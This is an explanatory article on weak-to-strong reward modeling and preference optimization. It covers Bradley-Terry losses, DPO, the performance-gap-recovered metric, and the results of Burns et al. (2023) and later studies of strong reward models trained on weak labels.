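# Weak-to-strong reward modeling and preference optimization

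## Preference labels, reward models and the measures used

Weak-to-strong reward modeling trains a capable AI model on the judgments of a less capable judge. The judge, a smaller model or a person, picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns from many such choices to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score well. Preference optimization is the broader term for this last step, and it includes methods that train the policy directly on the choices, without a separate reward model.

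Language models are usually trained on preference comparisons after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Comparisons come last partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it is often easier to get people to say which of two answers is better than to get experts to write good ones.

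The method depends on a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably check whether the code does what the user asked or is safe to run. A judge can still label it, but some of the labels will be wrong, and a model trained on them may copy the mistakes. It may instead do better than its judge, because pre-training has already given it much of the relevant skill and the labels only need to bring that skill out. Researchers call this second outcome weak-to-strong generalization.

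### From a judge's choice to a reward model

In an invented example, a prompt asks how many four-digit PIN codes have no repeated digit. Answer A gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 in one line. Answer B argues at some length that the first digit cannot be zero and gives 9 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 4,536. A is right, since a PIN can begin with zero. A small model acting as the weak judge prefers B, perhaps because the longer answer looks more careful. The prompt, the two answers and the label favoring B make up one preference pair, and nothing in the pair shows that the label is wrong.

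Real judges have biases of this kind. When Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare summaries using a simple prompt, it favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. In the same study, human raters agreed with each other on 65% of comparisons when the two summaries were close in quality, and on 87% when one came from a clearly worse setting. So even the labels treated as correct in this field often record what most raters preferred, with a good deal of noise.

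To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

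Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the judge's choices probable. With a hard label, which records only the winner, the loss for one pair is

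loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

A soft label keeps the judge's degree of confidence as well. If q is the probability that the weak judge gives to B winning, and p is the probability that follows from the student's own scores, the loss becomes

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) train their strong reward models on this second form, as Burns and colleagues did.

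Hard and soft labels affect the student differently when the weak judge is wrong. Suppose the right answer is A, but the judge's scores put B ahead by 0.4, so the soft label is q = σ(0.4), about 0.60. The strong student starts with A ahead by 0.8, so its predicted probability that B is better is p = σ(−0.8), about 0.31. The gradient on the student's score difference is proportional to the gap between label and prediction, which is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 with a hard label and 0.60 − 0.31 = 0.29 with a soft one. The soft loss is lowest when the student puts B ahead by exactly 0.4, while the hard loss keeps falling as B's lead grows. Soft labels therefore limit the damage from mistakes the judge was unsure about, but they do little against confident mistakes, since a q of 0.95 is almost a hard label.

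One bad pair rarely has much effect, because the student learns from thousands of them. The students in Le and colleagues' experiments each trained on between about 3,900 and 57,700 pairs. Errors without a pattern partly cancel over that many examples, but a steady preference for long answers doesn't, and the student can learn it as though it were part of the task. Burns and colleagues similarly note that a weak model's errors depend on the particular example, which makes them much harder to deal with than label noise spread evenly over the data.

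### From scores to a policy

The next step is to train the policy on the scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the policy and π₀ is the model from which it started. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024)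 write in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* that the policy hardly changes if β is too high, but can drift far from the starting model and exploit flaws in the reward if β is too low.

Such flaws exist because the score is a proxy reward, a learned estimate of the true reward, which is the quality people want. In the PIN example, the true reward is higher for A, but the proxy reward is higher for B. Overoptimization occurs when training a policy keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

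The penalized objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to see what a weak judge's preference turns into. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimization, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the distribution

πᵣ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

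plus a term that doesn't depend on π. Z(x) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are the same, so πᵣ is the best policy. In words, it is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β) and then rescaled.

In the invented example, the starting model writes A 60% of the time and B 40%, ignoring other answers, and the trained reward model has learned the judge's lead of 0.4 for B. With β = 1, the best policy writes B about 50% of the time. With β = 0.1, it writes B about 97% of the time, even though B is wrong and the judge was only 60% sure of it. These figures are for the exact optimum, and real training may stop well short of it, but β = 0.1 was the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with the method described next.

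### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[πᵣ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), since nobody can sum over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Substituting this expression for both answers makes the Z(x) terms cancel. If the model in training takes the place of πᵣ, the loss for one pair is then

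loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred | x) / π₀(preferred | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)] )

This is the hard-label reward-model loss with the score replaced by β times a log-probability ratio, a quantity researchers call the implicit reward. In the example with β = 0.1, B's probability rises from 40% to about 97% and A's falls from 60% to about 3%. The logarithms of these after-to-before ratios are 0.89 and −3.11. Their difference is 4, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 0.4, the lead the judge gave B. An implicit reward can be computed from any model that has "before" and "after" versions available, and Zhu and colleagues use one from a small model to train a larger model.

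DPO removes the separate reward model, but the labels still determine which answer the policy is trained to prefer. A pair gets more weight the more strongly the policy's implicit reward disagrees with its label. This is sensible when the labels are good, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But when a weak judge mislabels a pair that the policy already ranks correctly, the weighting gives the bad label extra influence.

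"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but did not use a deliberately weaker judge. In summarization, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The paper left open how overoptimization would show up in DPO.

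Best-of-n sampling needs no policy training. The starting model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If the model writes B 40% of the time and the reward model ranks B above A, then best-of-4 returns B whenever at least one of the four samples is B, which happens 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, of the time. Any lead in B's reward score, even 0.01, gives the same 87%. No answer can become more than n times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the starting model is at most log n, or about 1.4 for n = 4 and 4.9 for n = 128. Best-of-n takes a lot of compute to run, since every query needs n answers, but it is useful in research because it tests the reward model without the added effects of a reinforcement learning algorithm.

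### Weak supervisor, strong student, strong ceiling

To test whether a student has surpassed its supervisor, researchers need a setting where better labels exist but can be withheld. Burns and colleagues set up a comparison of three models that most later work has copied. For reward models, the experimenters train a small model, the weak supervisor, on half of the human comparisons and use it to label the other half. They train a larger model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Then they train the same larger model on reference labels to get the strong ceiling. All three models are scored on the same test comparisons, by the share on which each agrees with the human choice.

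The usual summary is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

A PGR of zero means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means that it does as well as if it had learned from the reference labels. Researchers can compute PGR only in staged experiments, because it requires a ceiling model trained on reference labels, which do not exist in the situation that motivates the research.

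PGR is also sensitive to small errors in accuracy when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the weak supervisor is right on 62% of test pairs, the student on 63% and the ceiling on 70%, the student has recovered one point out of eight, a PGR of 12.5%. But if the student's true accuracy is one point lower or higher, the PGR is zero or 25%. Errors of this size are ordinary, since a test set of about 2,300 pairs gives a standard error of roughly one point at 63% accuracy. Le and colleagues' test sets had between 915 and 2,332 pairs. Testing all three models on the same pairs removes some, but not all, of this error from the differences between their accuracies.

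Published results show the same magnification. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is around 20 points, a student accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points becomes a PGR of 42.1% ± 4.2 points. The gap was much narrower when Le and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on comparisons between safer and less safe answers. The weak supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 88.79%, so a gain of 0.82 points over a gap of 0.08 gives a PGR of about 1,000%. Each model's accuracy had a standard deviation of over 0.4 points across three training runs, several times the gap, so that PGR carries almost no information. Le and colleagues warn about this and also report the plain difference in accuracy, which is safer to use when the gap is only a few points.

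PGR can exceed 100% even when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling isn't tiny. In a mathematics experiment from *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4% of problems, the ceiling 19.6% and the best student from the first stage of the method 21.2%, for a PGR of 119.5%. This is possible because the ceiling is one particular training run on reference labels, and a different procedure can beat it. Comparing PGRs between supervisors is even less reliable, because changing the supervisor changes the denominator. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models and finds nothing meaningful in how it varies among them.

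PGR also leaves out a practical alternative, which is to train the strong model directly on a few correct labels, without a weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds this baseline through an outperforming ratio, which divides the baseline's excess error by the student's. If the ratio is below 1, the strong model would have done better on the few correct labels, and with less compute. A student can have a fairly good PGR and still have a ratio below 1.

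### Better judges and better policies

When the student is a reward model, all of these measures assess whether it judges better than its supervisor. Whether a policy trained on the weak signal becomes better is a separate question, and a positive answer to one does not settle the other.

A policy can improve even if the student is no more accurate than its judge. Suppose a model gives a good answer half the time, and a judge chooses between two of its answers to each prompt. Half of the pairs contain one good answer and one bad one. A judge that is right on 62% of those pairs raises the share of good answers from 50% to 56%. The invented student, at 63%, raises it to 56.5%, and the ceiling, at 70%, raises it to 60%. Most of the student's improvement comes from having a judge that is better than chance, and only half a point comes from the gain that the PGR of 12.5% measures.

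Two reward models with the same accuracy can also have different effects on the policies trained on them. For example, two models might both be right on 70% of test pairs, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them by overrating long answers. A policy trained hard on the second can easily raise its score by writing longer answers, and will soon write answers longer than any in the test set. Accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, whereas optimization pushes the policy toward whichever answers score highest, including those that score highly by mistake.

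Picking the best of even a few answers is harder than judging pairs. Le and colleagues ran a small best-of-4 test on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. A reward model trained on weak labels in the plain way ranked 76.4% of pairs correctly, but it put the best of four answers first only 53.6% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They leave reinforcement learning and DPO to later work. Burns and colleagues, whose strong reward models typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap, also did not train a policy. They took accuracy as the goal and listed as an open problem whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up under reinforcement learning.

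Answering the second question requires a measure of quality that was not used in training. In their experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could plot that reward against KL divergence. They had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. This win rate also depends on a judge, and GPT-4 favored long summaries until they changed its prompt to ask for concise ones.

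## The 2023 reward-model experiments and why their gains were small

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. As part of that work, Burns and colleagues tried weak-to-strong training on three kinds of task: 22 public language datasets, chess puzzles, and the human comparisons that OpenAI had used to train reward models for ChatGPT. They released the results in December 2023 and published a revised version at ICML in 2024. Strong students beat their weak supervisors in almost every case, but only by a little on the ChatGPT comparisons, for reasons that are still partly unclear.

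### The experiment and its result

Every model in the experiment was a base model from the GPT-4 family, meaning it had been pre-trained but not trained further. The models shared a general architecture and a pre-training dataset but differed in size, and the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power to pre-train as the smallest. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the exact percentages now matter less than the reasons behind them.

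Each item in the comparison data contained a conversation ending with a user message, several candidate replies, and human labelers' choices between pairs of those replies. Burns and colleagues used their usual setup of a weak supervisor, a strong student and a strong ceiling. They split the data in half, used soft weak labels, and computed each score with a linear layer. They trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) without early stopping.

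PGR, the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, was usually about 10%. It almost never went above 20%, even when the student had only moderately more compute than its supervisor. The paper's accuracy plots for this task run from 60% to 72%, so the gap was at most about 12 points, and closing a tenth of it would add at most about one correct choice per hundred pairs.

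| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | ChatGPT comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain training on weak labels | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the gap in size is small | About 10%; almost never above 20% |
| Weak labels | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |

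The columns differ in more than the task. The language figure is a median over 22 datasets, while the reward-model figure comes from a single mixture of comparison data. In the example that opens the paper, the student is GPT-4 for language and chess, but a model at the level of GPT-3.5 for reward modeling. PGR rose with student size on the language tasks, so a smaller language student would have narrowed the contrast. Early stopping on weak labels also raised the language students' PGR by about 5 points. These differences may explain some of the contrast between the columns, but probably not most of it.

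These results cover only the reward models' accuracy, since Burns and colleagues did not study the reinforcement-learning step. In the 2023 version, their main conclusion was that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models, which they softened to "may" in the 2024 version. The softer wording fits the evidence better, since a reward model that recovers a tenth of the accuracy gap might still improve a policy.

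Both versions list the difference between the language tasks and reward modeling as an open question, but their experiments support some possible explanations more than others.

### Whether base models represent the comparison

Pre-training teaches a base model to continue text, which is a different task from judging which of two replies a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that base models may not represent this comparison "naturally or saliently", which could explain the small gains. They use "salient" loosely to describe a concept that is easy to bring out of a model, and they say the field still lacks a good definition.

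Many of the language tasks do seem to be salient in this sense. On seven of the tasks, the researchers prompted models with five correctly labeled examples instead of training them. For the largest models, prompting worked about as well as full training on many of these tasks. One reason could be that the pre-training text probably contained questions much like those in the public datasets. But exposure to a task isn't necessary for a large gain. In a separate experiment, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures for two much stronger vision models that had never seen a classification label. With only a linear layer trained on AlexNet's labels, the stronger models recovered 58% and 42% of the gap.

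To make the comparison task more salient, Burns and colleagues added a step before the training on weak labels. They trained the strong model to predict the text of the replies in the ChatGPT data, without the human ratings. This unsupervised finetuning covered all the replies, including those ranked worst, so it didn't directly reveal which reply in a pair labelers had preferred. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on online reviews without sentiment labels developed a clear internal representation of sentiment.

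The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. It also improved the ceiling model, so the researchers compared the student with a ceiling model that had gone through the same step.

Even with that adjustment, PGR can be misleading, because the weak supervisor in the main version of the test did not get the extra step. Suppose that the supervisor scores 62%, the student 62.8% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 10%. If unsupervised finetuning makes large models one point better, whatever labels they train on afterwards, the student rises to 63.8% and the ceiling to 71%. PGR doubles to 1.8 / 9, or 20%, even though the student is still 7.2 points behind the ceiling. Burns and colleagues ran a second version in which every model, including the supervisors, received the extra step. PGR still improved, so a general improvement in large models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

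Another concern is that some of the replies came from people or stronger models. Learning to predict these replies may teach the student what a good reply looks like, which is information a weak supervisor could not have supplied. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this possible leakage and suggest that later work collect replies only from weaker models.

Developers normally start a reward model from a language model already trained on examples of good answers, but the students with a PGR of 10% started from raw base models. Skipping this step may explain part of the poor result. Le and colleagues later found that students that started from instruction-tuned models often came close to their ceilings when tested on the data source they trained on, though these experiments also changed the data and the labelers.

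Of the explanations considered here, salience has the best experimental support, but only indirectly, through its effect on accuracy. The researchers did measure salience more directly on some of the language tasks, using a linear probe, which freezes the model and trains one linear layer on its internal activations. With correct labels, probes on the base models averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for training the whole model. When the models were first trained on weak labels and then probed with correct ones, the probes' average rose to 78%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answer easier to read from the activations, even though the models' own outputs were still noticeably less accurate than the probes. A similar probe on the ChatGPT comparisons, before and after unsupervised finetuning, would show whether that finetuning makes human preferences easier to read from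 the activations.

### Copying the weak supervisor's errors

With unlimited data, plain training should teach the student to imitate the weak labels perfectly, including their mistakes, which would give a PGR of zero. Any gain depends on the student imitating them imperfectly, for instance because it learns the general pattern in the labels before it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes.

Burns and colleagues tracked agreement with the human labels throughout training on the ChatGPT comparisons. For students not much larger than their supervisors, accuracy usually rose until the end of training. For much larger students, it often rose at first and then started falling well before the end of the first epoch. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, can't explain a fall that early. The student was getting better at predicting the supervisor's mistakes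 on pairs it had not seen.

When the researchers picked the stopping point with the best accuracy on the human test labels, PGR typically rose by about 5 points. They call this cheating, since those labels would not exist in real weak supervision. The figure may also be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favors those that came out high by chance. A small set of trusted labels would not be enough to choose the stopping point, because 5 points of PGR on an eight-point gap is only 0.4 points of accuracy, and detecting a difference that small takes many thousands of comparisons.

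The gains from unsupervised finetuning and ideal stopping add up. Together they raised PGR to about 30% to 40%, similar to the results on language and chess, but more than half of the gap remained. Only unsupervised finetuning would be available in practice.

Early stopping can only undo copying that happens late in training, however. A student might copy many of its supervisor's errors from the start, and no choice of stopping point would show it. A better measure is how often the student makes the same choice as its supervisor. Let w be the supervisor's accuracy, k the share of its correct choices that the student matches, and m the share of its wrong choices that the student matches. There are only two answers to choose from, so a student that departs from a wrong choice is right, and its accuracy is

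student accuracy = w · k + (1 − w) · (1 − m)

Suppose a hypothetical supervisor is 62% accurate, and its student agrees with 95% of its correct choices and 89% of its wrong ones. The student's accuracy is 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.11, or about 63%. The student corrects about 4% of all pairs but gets wrong about 3% that the supervisor got right, so the net gain is only about 1 percentage point. To reach a ceiling of 70% without getting more of those pairs wrong, it would have to reject 29% of the supervisor's wrong choices instead of 11%.

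Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, on both the ChatGPT comparisons and the other tasks. Students were therefore copying some errors. Larger students copied less than smaller ones, even though they have more capacity to fit any set of labels. The researchers conclude that pre-trained models may not easily reproduce the mistakes of smaller pre-trained models, at least with limited training data.

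Copying matters more when the supervisor's errors are easier to predict. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested this on a dataset of science questions. They built weak supervisors that used only some of the numerical features inside a language model, while the student used all of them and could therefore imitate each supervisor perfectly. The student did hardly any better than its supervisor. Then they replaced the weak labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the weak labels' error rate. The student was now much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the labels of one of the weak supervisors. The student filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, recovering roughly that supervisor's original accuracy.

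In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to each prompt in the language tasks stating the weak supervisor's answer, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for favoring its own confident predictions over the weak labels, average PGR was still only 4.6%, compared with around 80% on the original tasks.

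So copying a supervisor's errors can by itself wipe out weak-to-strong gains. This is worrying for human supervision, because a model that has read a great deal of human writing may be much better at predicting people's mistakes than these students were at predicting a smaller model's. But all of these experiments used language tasks with errors that the researchers controlled, so they don't show whether the weak reward models' errors were as easy to copy.

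Several results suggest that copying is not the main reason why reward modeling did worse than the language tasks. If late copying were the main difference, reward modeling should lose more performance by the end of training. But stopping at the ideal point raised PGR by about 15 points over the end of training on the language tasks, three times as much as on the ChatGPT comparisons, though the language students had more time to overfit because they trained for two epochs instead of one.

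Attempts to make copying harder also helped little. In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels. The students reproduced the labels less well, especially early on, but did not end up more accurate. Common ways of limiting how closely a model fits its training data, such as stronger weight decay and dropout, gave no significant improvement either. The researchers did not tune these methods fully, so the methods could work better than these results suggest. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, concludes that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels to prevent overfitting.

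The confidence loss worked far better on the language tasks than on reward modeling, raising the median PGR on those tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student. The paper's best method for reward modeling was unsupervised finetuning. That would make sense if students copy more of their supervisor's errors when the task is less salient to them. A student can only correct a bad label if it already represents a better answer, and a base model that doesn't clearly represent which reply people prefer has little basis for departing from its supervisor's labels.

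### Why intermediate models did not help

If the gap between supervisor and student is too large, a natural remedy is to train a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before. Burns and colleagues improved PGR substantially on chess puzzles by adding two intermediate models, but they saw no improvement in preliminary experiments on the ChatGPT comparisons.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* attributes the difference between chess and reward modeling to how performance gap recovered (PGR) changes with the size of the gap between the weak and strong models. In chess, PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so several small steps did better than one large one. For reward models, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the gap grew, which leaves less to gain from small steps.

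A rough calculation supports this, although it still predicts some gain. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 62%, the final model's ceiling is 70%, two intermediate models have ceilings evenly spaced between those values, and PGR is 10% at each step. The first intermediate model then reaches 62.3%, the second 62.8% and the final model 63.5%. A single step would reach 62.8%. The intermediate models therefore raise overall PGR from 10% to about 19%, but they raise accuracy by only 0.7 points, which a preliminary experiment could easily miss. The real gain might be even smaller, because each student passes on some of the errors it copied from the previous model. The negative result shows that intermediate models do not easily fix the low PGR in reward modeling, but it is little evidence of what causes it.

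### Noise in the human labels

Because human labels are noisy, even a perfect reward model would fail to match some of the test labels. This explains why a ceiling model might score only about 70%. But if the noise is uniform, it has no effect on PGR, so it doesn't explain the small gains.

To see this, suppose that every pair has a truly better reply and that a model picks it with probability a. Each test label is wrong with probability e, independently of the pair and of the model's choice. The model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong:

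measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Noise shrinks every accuracy toward 50% by the same factor, 1 − 2e. Let w, s and c be the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, the strong student and the ceiling. In each difference between two measured accuracies the added e drops out, and the factor then cancels between numerator and denominator:

measured PGR = (1 − 2e)(s − w) / [(1 − 2e)(c − w)] = (s − w) / (c − w)

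For example, suppose the weak supervisor, the strong student and the strong ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 72% and 90%. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracies are 60%, 61% and 70%. These are much lower, but PGR is still 10%, because it is 2 / 20 with the true accuracies and 1 / 10 with the measured ones.

Label noise makes the estimate of PGR less certain because it shrinks the accuracy differences between models while the sampling error stays about the same. With 5,000 test pairs, the student's measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. On a gap of 10 points, that alone makes PGR uncertain by about 7 points. Without label noise, the gap would be 20 points and the uncertainty about 3 points. Matching that with noisy labels would take roughly four times as many test pairs. The added uncertainty could scatter individual PGRs widely around the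 true value, but it wouldn't keep them near 10% across many pairs of models.

Real label noise, however, is heavier when two replies are close in quality. Each pair then counts toward measured PGR with its own weight of 1 − 2e, so the result depends on which pairs the student improves on. For example, say half of the test pairs are clear, with 5% wrong labels, and half are close, with 40% wrong labels. The ceiling leads the supervisor by 10 points on the clear pairs and by 30 on the close ones. A student with a true PGR of 10% would then have a measured PGR of 24% if all its gains were on clear pairs, but only 5% if they were all on close pairs.

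Noise could therefore hide a large success only if the student improved mainly on the pairs with the worst labels. In this example, even if the true PGR were 50% and every gain were on a close pair, the measured PGR would be 27%. Breaking down the reward models' results by labeler agreement would show whether something like this happened.

The argument so far covers only noise in the test labels. The ceiling model and the weak supervisor also trained on human labels, and noise in those labels could lower the accuracy of both. A lower ceiling would tend to raise PGR, while a worse supervisor would give the student worse labels to learn from. The net effect could raise or lower PGR, although random errors in training labels do relatively little harm when there are enough examples, as the experiment with science questions showed.

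### Habits that only the ceiling learns

Labelers can also be consistent in ways that have little to do with quality. For example, labelers working from the same instructions might regularly favor replies that begin with a direct answer, or that refuse a request in a particular tone. If the labelers for the training and test data share these habits, a large model trained on their choices can learn them and score better on the test. The small supervisor may be unable to detect these habits. If so, its labels won't reflect them, and a student trained only on those labels cannot learn them, however capable it is.

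This hypothesis would explain why reward modeling differs from the language tasks. A strong model may already know the answers to science questions from pre-training, but it may have learned little there about the particular group of people whose choices the preference labels record. Unlike random noise, the group's shared habits don't cancel out of PGR, because they raise the ceiling without changing the student's performance.

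The published numbers put a rough limit on how much habits can explain. Suppose a fraction h of the gap comes from habits the student cannot learn, and the student recovers half of the rest, as the largest students often did on the language tasks. PGR is then 0.5 × (1 − h), so a PGR of 10% requires h to be 80%. But unsupervised finetuning and ideal stopping together raised PGR to between 30% and 40%, which means the student was unable to learn at most 60% to 70% of the gap. Habits alone therefore do not quite explain the low PGR. The limit is loose because the replies used in unsupervised finetuning may have shown some of the labelers' preferred style, and because the reported PGRs are approximate.

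A direct test would score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the same pairs of replies twice, first against the original labelers' choices and then against those of new labelers given different instructions. If much of the ceiling's lead over the student disappeared with the new labels, the lead must have come largely from the original labelers' habits. Burns and colleagues did not run this test, and no later study appears to have run it.

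The nearest evidence comes from Le and colleagues, who trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind, with different prompts, reply styles and label sources. A Qwen3 student trained on harmlessness comparisons beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset, but by only 0.52 points on another. Another student, trained with the confidence loss, beat its supervisor on its own dataset but scored 0.39 points below it on a different one. Differences this small are close to the variation between training runs, but Le and colleagues found similarly unstable transfer across several datasets and two model families. They conclude that training on weak labels can make a student rely on patterns specific to one dataset.

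That supports one half of the hypothesis, that success on a preference test can depend on features specific to the dataset, but it counts somewhat against the other half. These students were trained without the original labels for their training pairs, so any dataset-specific patterns they learned must have come from the weak supervisor's labels or from the choice of prompts and replies. The supervisors were instruction-tuned models with one to two billion parameters and may have learned habits that the smallest models in the 2023 experiments missed. Because the prompts and replies changed along with the labelers, the results can't separate a labeler's habits from other differences between the datasets.

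## Later tests of strong reward models trained on weak labels

Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the 2023 reward-model experiments because the models and comparisons were private. Later studies used open models and public preference data. In some, the student lost accuracy, and in others it matched its ceiling, so reward modeling does not always produce the earlier PGR of about 10%.

### Students on their own dataset and on others

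Le and colleagues used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). In one set of experiments, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. In the other, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters supervised one with 8 billion. The researchers trained each supervisor and student on a single dataset, then tested both on held-out pairs from that dataset and, without further training, on the other two datasets in the same category.

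The second test is harder because the datasets differ in more than their prompts. Preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Human annotators graded the answers in HelpSteer3, while the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4.

Le and colleagues report three differences in accuracy alongside PGR:

- The raw gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they trained on.
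- The out-of-distribution gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the out-of-distribution gain minus any accuracy the student lost, relative to its supervisor, on its own dataset.

The net score matters for methods such as SEAM, which Li, Miao and colleagues introduced in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). In SEAM, the strong model writes out its reasoning about two answers, and the weak model then picks the label. When Le and colleagues used SEAM to train a Llama student on HelpSteer3, the student beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored only 58.36% on HelpSteer3, compared with the supervisor's 74.03%. Its net transfer score was therefore 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72.

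With plain training on weak labels, the two model families gave very different results. The Llama students beat their supervisors on all six of their own datasets. Their gains total 15.6 points, out of a total gap of 18.6 points between supervisors and ceilings, for a pooled PGR of 84%. The Qwen3 students beat their supervisors on only three of the six, with a net change of −1.2 points over a total gap of 7.9, for a pooled PGR of −16%. Most of the evidence for the claim that students come close to their ceilings therefore comes from the Llama models.

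Le and colleagues conclude that students can do well on their own dataset and still fail to transfer. Their accuracy figures for plain training support a milder version of this claim. In 24 tests on other datasets, the student beat its supervisor 22 times, tied once and lost once, by 0.04 points. The average gain was 2.4 points, twice the average on the students' own datasets. But the gains varied in size. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback gained 5.79 points on HelpSteer3 but only 0.60 on Anthropic Helpful. Results on a student's own dataset were also a poor guide to its gains on others. One Llama student gained 3.09 points on its own dataset, Anthropic Harmless, and nothing on RAIL, while a Qwen3 student lost 0.41 points on its own dataset, UltraFeedback, and gained 3.61 on HelpSteer3.

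Transfer looks worse when the plain students are compared with a strong model trained on correct labels from the target dataset, which they trailed by 6.4 points on average. But a strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset also trailed that model by 5.2 points, so using weak labels instead of correct ones accounted for only about 1.2 points of the gap. Most of the gap comes from a general weakness of reward models on unfamiliar data, which better supervision on the original dataset would not remove.

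### PGR with almost no gap

Two of the PGRs in this study, 1,537.5% and −1,315.4%, come from performance gaps too small to give a meaningful ratio. In the first case, a Qwen3 student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss beat its supervisor by 1.23 points, but the gap was only 0.08 points. In the second, a SEAM student scored 3.42 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, where the gap was 0.26 points.

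Neither change in accuracy is unusually large. With the Llama models' 3.17-point gap on Anthropic Helpful, the same gain would give a PGR of 39% and the same loss a PGR of −108%. Pooling the gains and gaps, as above, avoids the most extreme PGRs because it doesn't divide by a single tiny gap. The Qwen3 figure is still rather uncertain because the average gap was only 1.3 points.

### Keeping the student near its starting point

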